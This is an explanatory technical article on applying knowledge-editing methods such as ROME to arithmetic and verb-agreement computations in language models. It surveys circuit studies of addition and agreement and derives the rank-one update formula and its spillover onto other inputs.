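# Applying knowledge-editing methods to arithmetic, grammar and inference in language models

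## What a knowledge edit is, and what changes when its target is a computation

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes one chosen piece of a trained language model's behaviour without retraining the model. The usual target is a fact. A model that finished training before an election will keep naming the old head of government, and an editing method changes it to name the new one. Some methods rewrite a few of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Others leave the weights alone and supply a stored correction, a prompt or an extra vector while the model runs.

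Researchers have also tried these techniques on how a model adds two numbers, makes a verb agree with its subject, applies a formula or draws a conclusion from premises. These are computations because the model works out an answer from its inputs by a procedure that covers many cases, whereas in recall it retrieves one stored association. Researchers developed both the editing methods and their tests mainly for recall.

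### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numerals) and predicts the next token from those before it. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Two sorts of component write into it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) work on each token's vector separately, by multiplying it by one weight matrix, applying a non-linear function and multiplying by a second matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole step as

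$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$

where $h$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The vector that enters an MLP layer's second matrix is a key, and the vector that the matrix returns for it is a value. Rank-one and mass edits, the best-known weight edits, change which value a chosen key returns.

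A circuit is the subset of components and connections that produces a given behaviour. To find one, researchers have to intervene, because a component can be active without affecting the answer. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. If they run "37 + 58 =" but insert one attention head's output from "37 + 51 =", and the answer moves from 95 towards 88, that head carries information about the second number.

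Causal tracing, the form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used to look for where a model stores facts, takes three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gives the right answer. The last run keeps the noise but restores a single internal state to its clean value, to measure how much that state helps recover the answer. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle-layer state at the subject's last token raised it by 8.7 points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that position, and Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts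 about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name. That is why so many fact editors rewrite those layers. However, every prompt in the experiment had a named subject, and a sum has no subject in that sense.

### Editing a fact

Editing research usually treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object, which the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) writes as (s, r, o → o*). The edit's scope is the set of inputs whose answers it should change. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues pointed out in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) that the difficult inputs lie near the edge of this set. Some are in scope but require the model to reason about what the edit implies for them, and others only appear to be in scope.

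Researchers grade an edit on four measures. Suppose a researcher edits a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Generality is how often it gives the new answer to other inputs within the edit's scope, which for a fact are mostly rewordings, such as "In which city does the Space Needle stand?" Locality is how far answers outside the scope stay the same, so that other Seattle landmarks remain in Seattle and the tower keeps its height. Portability is whether the model uses the new content in further steps, such as answering "France" when asked which country the Space Needle is in.

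Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) formally define the first three measures in *Editing Large Language Models*. Reliability and generality, which they call "generalization", are the share of prompts on which the model's most probable answer is the new one. Locality is the share of prompts outside the edit's scope on which the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited one, whether or not that answer is right. They added portability because the usual paraphrase tests changed little more than the wording. Other papers use different names. Meng and colleagues call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) combine reliability and generality into one score, "edit success", and count a loss of general ability, such as commonsense reasoning, as a failure of locality. Collateral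 damage is a convenient term for all unwanted change outside the edit's scope, including changes in general ability.

An editing method can score high on one measure and low on another. Yao and colleagues tested ROME, the rank-one method of Meng and colleagues, on GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, with a standard set of counterfactual statements. ROME scored 99.8% on reliability, 86.6% on generality and 93.6% on locality. On portability, it scored 37.4% when the question used another name for the subject, 46.4% when the question went from object to subject, and 50.9% when the answer required one more step of reasoning. Fine-tuning a single layer scored 99.9% on reliability but left only 1% of the answers outside the edit's scope intact. All these scores come from edits made one at a time, each undone before the next. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) compared ten methods on edits that accumulate,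 and found that the reliability of ROME and several other weight-editing methods fell close to zero.

### Editing a procedure

A tester can list roughly what belongs to the Space Needle edit: one subject, its other names, some paraphrases and a few consequences. But a procedure covers an open set of inputs, which the model processes with shared components. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36 + 59 =". They extracted a unit from its MLP layers that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5 whatever the tens digits are, so the same unit can also help compute 86 + 19. Different operations can share components too. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit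 numbers, copied its weights into a larger one and trained that on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model used the copied addition circuits for both operations. An edit that alters shared components like these will change many related answers.

Suppose a researcher edits a model until it answers 96 instead of 95 for 37 + 58. At least three different changes could produce that answer. The edit might affect only this sum. It might affect every sum whose unit digits are 7 and 8, as if 7 + 8 were 16. Or it might make every sum one too high.

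| Prompt | Before the edit | This sum only | Unit digits 7 and 8 | Every sum one too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 + 58 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| thirty-seven plus fifty-eight | 95 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 27 + 18 | 45 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| 41 + 22 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 64 |

All three scopes require the same answer to the edited prompt and its rewording, so the two tests that matter most for a fact cannot distinguish between them. Only tests on other sums can, and what counts as a good answer there depends on which scope the researcher intended.

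An edit's scores depend heavily on what it was meant to change. Of the 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 have the unit digits 7 and 8. Suppose an edit raises exactly those 200 answers by one. If the researcher wanted the unit-digit change, the edit is perfect. If the aim was to raise every sum, generality is only about 2%. If the aim was to change only 37 + 58 and 58 + 37, the edit has wrongly changed 198 other answers, yet locality over all the other prompts is still 98%. Meng and colleagues noticed the same weakness in a standard test for facts, which draws prompts outside the edit's scope from a very large pool, although damage is most likely among close neighbours of the edited subject. For sums, the most useful test prompts are those like 27 + 18, which share part of the calculation with the edited sum.

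Portability raises a further difficulty, since someone has to decide what follows from the new answer. If only 37 + 58 changes, then 37 + 58 and 38 + 58 both equal 96, and the question "what is 96 − 58?" has two equally good answers. The unit-digit change creates the same ambiguity, and it leaves open whether the new rule applies in other columns, which would make 70 + 80 equal 160. Only the broadest of the three changes, raising every sum by one, has clear consequences to test. The order of the numbers still doesn't matter, the total and one number still determine the other, and adding three numbers gives a result exactly two too high.

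Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a single input-output pair leaves even many factual edits underdefined. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. In a footnote, they suggest that an assertion like 2 + 2 = 5 may conflict so strongly with everything else that no method of revising beliefs needs to handle it. That seems fair for a single false sum, but it is less convincing for a changed operation, which can be consistent and which a person could learn in a minute.

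Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, so they train their editor on examples from inside and outside the intended scope. The same approach works for sums. Adding "27 + 18 = 45" to the edit rules out the two wider readings, while adding "27 + 18 = 46" and "41 + 22 = 63" picks out the unit-digit reading. Without such examples, or at least a stated scope, a generality or locality score for a computation means very little.

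### Where recall shades into computation

The line between a stored fact and a computation is blurred, especially for small sums. A model may hold 7 + 8 = 15 in much the way it holds the capital of France. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) points out that the last digit of any product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can easily memorise how to find it. But a model that has memorised these one-digit products may not use them. On products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit an average probability of only 0.13, which rose to 0.43 when the researchers supplied all the digits before it.

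The natural way to test whether a model computes its answers is to give it inputs that were not in its training data. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small model on binary addition and multiplication, where similar inputs can have very different outputs, so blending remembered examples is of little use. The model still generalised beyond its training data. This test is harder to apply to a large model trained on much of the web, because one can rarely be sure that a two-digit sum is new to it. Researchers look inside such models instead, and they disagree about what they find. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the orderly appearance of information across the layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as a sign of computation rather than memory, but acknowledges a rival view that models add using a collection of pattern-matching shortcuts. The unit for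 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has features of both memory and computation. It works like an entry in a memorised table, but the model uses it as one step in a procedure that covers many sums.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, addressed the question by removing weights. They estimated how sharply a model's error changes, averaged over a large sample of text, when its weights move in a given direction. Directions score higher when they matter to many inputs than when they matter to only a few. They then deleted the low-scoring directions from the MLPs in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. Recitation of memorised passages dropped to between 3% and 16% of its former level. Accuracy on factual questions asked without a source text fell to 74–86% of its former level, and accuracy on arithmetic-heavy tasks fell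 further, to 66–74%, whereas logical reasoning kept 95–106%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced the original reasoning word for word but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The model may have memorised the sums, or exact calculation may depend on directions in the weights that little else uses. If the model memorised 37 + 58, the methods used to edit the Space Needle's location might also work on this sum, and the edit could be confined to it, but if the model calculates the answer, the same edit is likely to disturb 27 + 18 as well.

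## How language models compute sums and verb agreement

Editing a model's answer to 37 + 58 may also change its answer to 27 + 18, depending on how the model computes sums. Several research groups have traced this computation in open models, mostly with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They agree on how the numbers move through the network but disagree about what happens in the layers where the answer appears. For verb agreement, researchers have found that a handful of components account for most of one small model's behaviour.

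### The route of a sum

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave four models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". These models treat each number up to some limit as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer in one step, at the equals sign. The researchers ran activation patching on every attention head and MLP layer, using outputs from an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's probabilities moved from the first answer towards the second. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the components with large effects form this sequence:

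1. The first MLP layer processes each number and the operator on its own token.
2. A few attention heads copy information to the final token, each from a single position.
3. MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer at the final token.

To locate the last step, they trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the answer from the model's internal state. The probes succeeded only at the final token, and only from layer 16 onwards. They also replaced the output of every component outside the sequence with that component's average over arithmetic prompts. The model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

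Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the same route in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 448 attention heads. Patching 20 of the heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two numbers to the final token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then combine the numbers, and layers 19 to 27 turn the result into an answer token.

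Meng and colleagues found that the MLP layers that matter most for a fact act at the last token of the subject's name. In a sum, by contrast, the layers that produce the answer act at the equals sign, after attention has brought the two numbers together. In "37 + 58 =", the model has not yet read 58 when it processes 37, so an editor will not find the answer at the token "37".

### A bag of heuristics

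An MLP neuron is one entry in the vector between the layer's two weight matrices, so the activations of all the neurons make up the layer's key. Each neuron has an output vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a given operation. Over the 16 layers from the middle of Llama 3 8B to its end, that makes a set of 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations, and about 45% of each set is unique to its operation.

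They then plotted how each neuron's activation varied with the two operands. Many plots showed recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first operand is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder on division, or when the two operands are equal. Neurons that respond to only one operand often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

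Each neuron of this kind slightly raises the scores of a group of numbers, so no single neuron can pick out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. The model answers 158 because the small increases from different neurons add up to give that number the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic.

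Two experiments tested whether the neurons do what their labels suggest. In the first, the researchers silenced all the neurons of one type, such as those for an even first operand. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fitted the type, and by less on other prompts. In the second, they silenced neurons from every type that fitted a given prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons from types that did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, silencing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined.

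Prompts that the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons together promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly. An editor who wants to correct a sum therefore cannot count on finding a missing heuristic to add. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic will require changes to training or architecture, and that interventions after training, such as activation steering, will not be enough.

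The researchers acknowledge that the list of heuristics came from their own inspection of the plots. A neuron that matches "result between 150 and 180" may be part of a larger scheme that plots of single neurons do not show.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose such a scheme. Earlier researchers had trained tiny transformers on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that some of them placed numbers on a circle and added them by adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for this "Clock" algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned from general text. They modelled the internal state for a number $a$ as

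$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and $B(a)$ is a list of nine values: $a$ itself, and the pair $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair places the number on a circle, and $a$ itself places it along a line. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

The sum 37 + 58 shows how this could work. On the circle with period 10, 37 lies seven tenths of the way round and 58 lies eight tenths. The angles add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the units digit of the answer. On the circle with period 2, 37 is half a turn and 58 is no turn, so the sum is half a turn, the position for odd numbers. On the circle with period 100, 37 hundredths and 58 hundredths of a turn make 95 hundredths. The numbers 95 and 195 share the same position on all four circles,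 so the model would need the line to distinguish them.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum, replaced the state at the first number's token with the helix's approximation of the state for a different number, and measured how much the score of the corresponding answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real state for that number. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions reached 6.13, and a polynomial reached 3.09. Deleting the helix from the state hurt performance about as much as deleting the whole state. At the final token, a helix for the answer $a + b$ also fitted the state well, and at some layers it did better than a statistical summary with three times as many dimensions.

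This is strong evidence for how GPT-J represents the numbers and the answer, but the evidence for how it computes the answer from the numbers is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the MLP layers use identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but they could not isolate that calculation. The answer helix also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. For multiplication by 1.5, division by 5 and solving $x - a = 0$, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the model may use other features of numbers for those tasks.

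Other studies suggest that this account may not apply to other models. *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) analysed a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on arithmetic and also found periodic features, but the model's layers divided the work differently. MLP layers mainly approximated the size of the answer, while attention layers computed properties such as whether it was even. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition and found that minor changes to the training settings or starting weights could produce a qualitatively different algorithm, or several running in parallel.

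### One circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave models three-digit sums without carries, such as 347 + 231, and looked for neurons whose activations depended on the digits at one decimal place. A neuron that reacts similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 may be helping to add the units, since both sums require 7 + 1. The researchers grouped such neurons into separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

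They then tried to change one digit of an answer. While the model reads 347 + 231, which is 578, the researchers replace the units circuit's activations with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the model should answer 573. The table shows how often each intervention made the model switch to exactly the predicted number.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
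|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These figures come from the selection threshold that worked best for each circuit. Even so, most interventions on Llama 3 70B failed to produce the predicted number. When an intervention did change the answer, it mostly changed the intended digit. This is surprising for the Llama and OLMo models because they read and write 578 as one token and have no obvious need to handle its digits separately.

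Carrying seems to involve components outside the units circuit. The researchers replaced the units activations for 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries one into the tens. The change mostly favoured 572, which has the new units digit and the old tens digit, and favoured 582, which includes the carry, much less. An edit to the units circuit could therefore change the units digit without changing the carry that should go with it.

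The circuits for addition and subtraction were largely separate in Llama 3 8B. Among the 100 highest-ranked neurons for each operation, the overlap averaged 19% for the units digit, 9% for tens and 20% for hundreds. However, the circuits were large. On average, 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to at least one digit circuit, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The difference comes at least partly from the method. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varies with the digits, whereas Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer. Many neurons may vary with a digit without contributing much to the output.

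### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe a neuron whose activation has period 10 in $a + b$ as part of a helix, Nikankin and colleagues as a remainder heuristic, and Baeumel and colleagues as a units-digit neuron. In a small exploratory check, Baeumel and colleagues looked at the top 20 neurons per layer in each digit circuit and found many of the patterns from Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics, including a neuron for even results in the units circuit and a neuron for results between 900 and 999 in the hundreds circuit. They suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits.

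Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also fits this picture. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary, it describes two pathways, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that finds its exact units digit. The unit for numbers ending in 6 and 9, which Ameisen and colleagues extracted from the same model, would belong to the second pathway.

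The helix and heuristics accounts disagree about whether the model ever forms the sum as a single intermediate quantity. In the helix account, GPT-J has built a representation of $a + b$ by about layer 18, and later layers read the answer from it. In the heuristics account, many neurons contribute to the answer independently, and the sum exists only as the total of their contributions. The ablation experiments do not settle the question, because silencing neurons that each read part of a helix would also impair the model's answers to the prompts those neurons match.

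The accounts also differ on carrying. Adding angles on the circle with period 100 carries from the units to the tens automatically, since 37 hundredths of a turn plus 58 hundredths is 95 hundredths. Separate digit circuits need another mechanism for carrying, which Baeumel and colleagues have not yet found.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

All these studies used bare sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons when the same calculation is written as a word problem or a line of Python. The form affects accuracy. On the same pool of 2,520 multiplications, Llama 3 8B answered 75% correctly as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

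For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers of three Llama models by their effect on the answer and kept those near the top of all three rankings. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they included more. Once the shared set contained roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, it was enough for near-normal addition and subtraction in all three forms, with the attention heads and earlier layers left intact. Removing the shared set quickly destroyed performance, while removing an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

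Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that Llama 3 8B got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model has one arithmetic circuit, which the failed prompts do not activate properly.

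The copying experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a probe could already read the answer more than half the time. Copying may therefore have transferred an answer the model had already computed, rather than repaired the calculation. The experiment still shows that the different forms lead to the answer through the same neurons, which matters most for editing.

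It is less certain that those neurons play the same role each time. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three forms, and for the other operations the figure was between 20% and 25%. Exact agreement is a strict standard because one neuron can have several labels. When any two forms were compared, the overlap between a neuron's labels in one and its labels in the other averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

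### Two patterns of agreement in GPT-2

To make a verb agree with its subject, a model has to identify whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the verb's position, and favour the matching form. In "The key to the cabinets is", it also has to ignore the nearer noun, "cabinets". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) was the first detailed causal study of this process in transformers. It tested mainly GPT-2, in several sizes, on six sentence structures.

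They left the sentence unchanged but set one neuron to the value it would have had if a singular subject had been plural, or the reverse. They then measured how much this changed the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. When the verb directly followed the subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects of the strongest neurons grew towards the top of the network. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top.

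Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two patterns as two mechanisms, one for when the subject and verb are adjacent and one for when they are separated. Transformer-XL, another model that reads from left to right, showed the same split. XLNet showed a single pattern for all structures, possibly because its training uses many different word orders. Finlayson and colleagues infer the two mechanisms from where the effects occur. They did not disable one mechanism and show that the other still worked.

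They also compared the top 5% of neurons across structures. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, similar structures shared more of these neurons than dissimilar ones. The researchers displayed that layer because it best matched their predictions, so the tendency is less clear in other layers. If the tendency is real, an edit to agreement across one kind of phrase should partly carry over to similar phrases, and less to simple sentences.

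### An agreement circuit during training

A later study, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), follows the circuit as it develops, using saved checkpoints of pythia-1b, which has 16 layers and about a billion parameters, and of ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m. The test sentences came in pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and a model had to prefer the right verb for both to get a pair right. At step 512 of training, every model got fewer than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% and pythia-1b scored 99%. By the end of training, these scores had fallen to 91.7% and 94.8%.

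Meanwhile, the neurons responsible for agreement kept changing. The researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons at the subject's token that accounted for at least half of the agreement behaviour. In most of the models, this set shrank until about halfway through training, though unevenly. In pythia-1b, it contained 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end.

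The attention heads that carry the information changed as well. Early in training, pythia-1b relied on two heads in layer 15. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and the neurons gradually shifted from the old heads to the new one. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

They assembled a circuit of only 18 neurons and one attention head for the fully trained pythia-1b. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural subjects. The head in layer 13 carries the information to the final token, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the verb. Some of those eight make the correct form less likely.

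They judged this circuit by an agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. In the intact model $G$ was 3.48, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1 for the right verb. With the circuit's activations set to their averages, $G$ fell to 0.76, so the circuit is necessary for

$(3.48 - 0.76)/3.48 = 78\%$

of the gap. With activations from the sentence with the opposite subject, $G$ fell to −2.29, or odds of about 10 to 1 for the wrong verb. A complete reversal would have been −3.48, so the circuit achieves 83% of the possible change. Intervening on the same head and every neuron at the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, gave only slightly higher figures of 83% and 88%.

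The circuit also works on sentences other than those used to find it. On examples from Wikipedia it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. It did somewhat worse on simple sentences with no intervening phrase, and it failed when the researchers added an adverb. Finlayson and colleagues had found a separate pattern for adjacent subjects and verbs in GPT-2, and these weaknesses may have a similar cause. Within the attention head, a single direction out of 256 carried nearly all the information about number. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues selected and pruned the neurons partly by hand, and they do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also contribute.

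### What an editor would have to change

An edit that turns 37 + 58 into 96 could apply to that sum only, to every sum with the unit digits 7 and 8, or to every sum. None of the studies found a component that is used for only one sum. In the heuristics account, the model produces 95 through small contributions from neurons across 16 layers. An editor could leave those neurons unchanged and add one strong push towards 96 in a single layer, but only if 37 + 58 produces a distinctive key there, which is doubtful. Among the addition neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three forms, labels for patterns in the result were much more common than labels for patterns in the operands. Two sums with the same answer, such as 37 + 58 and 40 + 55, are therefore likely to have similar keys in those layers.

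The units circuit is the natural target for changing the unit digit. But it is large, and an editor would have to change its response to 7 and 8 without affecting its response to 6 and 9, whose sum also ends in 5. The edit would probably leave carries unchanged. It might also leave subtraction mostly unaffected, since the highest-ranked neurons for addition and subtraction differ. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J uses the same helix of numbers for both operations, so editing that representation would put subtraction at risk.

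Raising every sum by one would be simplest if the model represents the answer as a helix. The editor would have to turn the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 by 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 and 1/100 of a turn respectively, and move the state one step along the line. This requires few changes in few places, but adding a fixed vector would not be enough, because it would shift the circles without turning them. In all three cases, a change to the neurons that produce the answer should also affect word problems and code. That helps generality if the editor wants the new rule to apply everywhere, and is collateral damage if not.

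For agreement, an editor has a much smaller part of the model to target, at least in pythia-1b. But even with the whole circuit averaged out, the model still favoured the right verb by about 2 to 1, so an edit meant to reverse agreement has to overcome the remaining routes as well. The leading heads also change during training, so an edit aimed at those of an early checkpoint could miss the main route in the finished model. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tested only subject-verb agreement in English, so it remains open whether the same 18 neurons also help the model choose between "this" and "these", or between "it" and "they".

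## Rank-one and mass edits applied to a calculation

ROME and its successors change an MLP layer's second weight matrix so that it returns a new value for a chosen key. The same matrix acts on every key, so the formula for the change also gives its effect on every other input, including every other sum. Meng and colleagues designed ROME for facts and did not investigate numerical knowledge. Its effect on a sum such as 37 + 58 is therefore deduced from the algebra and from circuit studies of arithmetic, not from experiments.

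### The rank-one formula

Let $W$ be the second matrix of one MLP layer, so that the value for a key $k$ is $Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that holds many key-value pairs, and they insert a new pair in three steps.

1. They choose the key $k^*$. They run the model on text that ends with the subject, such as "Space Needle", and record the key at the subject's last token. Earlier words alter this key slightly, so they average it over a sample of random openings.
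2. They choose the value $v^*$. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit does not turn the tower into something else.
3. They change $W$ so that it returns $v^*$ for $k^*$ and disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible.

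The third step has an exact solution, which Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive in full. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ their values. If training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit between them, then $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. The editor wants the matrix $W'$ that minimises $\lVert W'K - V\rVert^2$ while satisfying $W'k^* = v^*$ exactly. Adding a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for that constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

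$W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k^{*\top}$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$W' = W + \dfrac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$

The edit adds output in the direction $v^* - Wk^*$, and the row vector $(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$ determines how much it adds for a given input.

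$C$ is the uncentered covariance of the keys and measures how strongly ordinary text activates each direction in key space. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, taken from all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to the directions that ordinary text activates strongly, so the edit responds mainly to what is unusual about $k^*$.

Some ROME edits make a model collapse immediately. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced such collapses to irregularities in ROME's code rather than its formula. So if a model collapsed after an edit to a sum, that would not prove the sum was impossible to edit.

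### How much of an edit reaches another input

Multiplying the new matrix by any other key $k$ shows what the edit does there:

$W'k - Wk = p\,(v^* - Wk^*)$, where $p = \dfrac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$

A rank-one edit adds the same vector for every input, scaled by a fraction $p$ that equals 1 at the edited key. Hu and colleagues isolated $p$ to explain why repeated edits ruin a model. Each edit adds its own vector to every stored value, scaled by that edit's $p$ for the value.

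A layer with two neurons is enough to show how $p$ behaves. Let $k^* = (3, 1)$ and $k = (3, -1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, so that ordinary text uses both neurons equally, then

$p = \dfrac{3 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1)}{3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1} = \dfrac{8}{10} = 0.8$

Now suppose that ordinary text drives the first neuron much harder than the second, so that $C = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k^* = (0.3, 1)$, and

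$p = \dfrac{0.3 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1)}{0.3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1} = \dfrac{-0.1}{1.9} \approx -0.05$

The keys have not changed, but the second input now receives almost none of the edit. Both keys have a 3 in the first position, but this overlap has little effect because most text produces large activations there. The fraction can also exceed 1. With the same $C$, the key $(3, 2)$ receives about 1.5 times as much of the edit as the prompt the researcher meant to change.

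A high $p$ helps generality for inputs within the edit's scope but is collateral damage for inputs outside it. The formula does not represent the scope, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) draws a similar distinction for facts. When keys are close, an edit spreads to neighbouring facts, which is useful if their answers should change in compatible ways and harmful if they need different changes.

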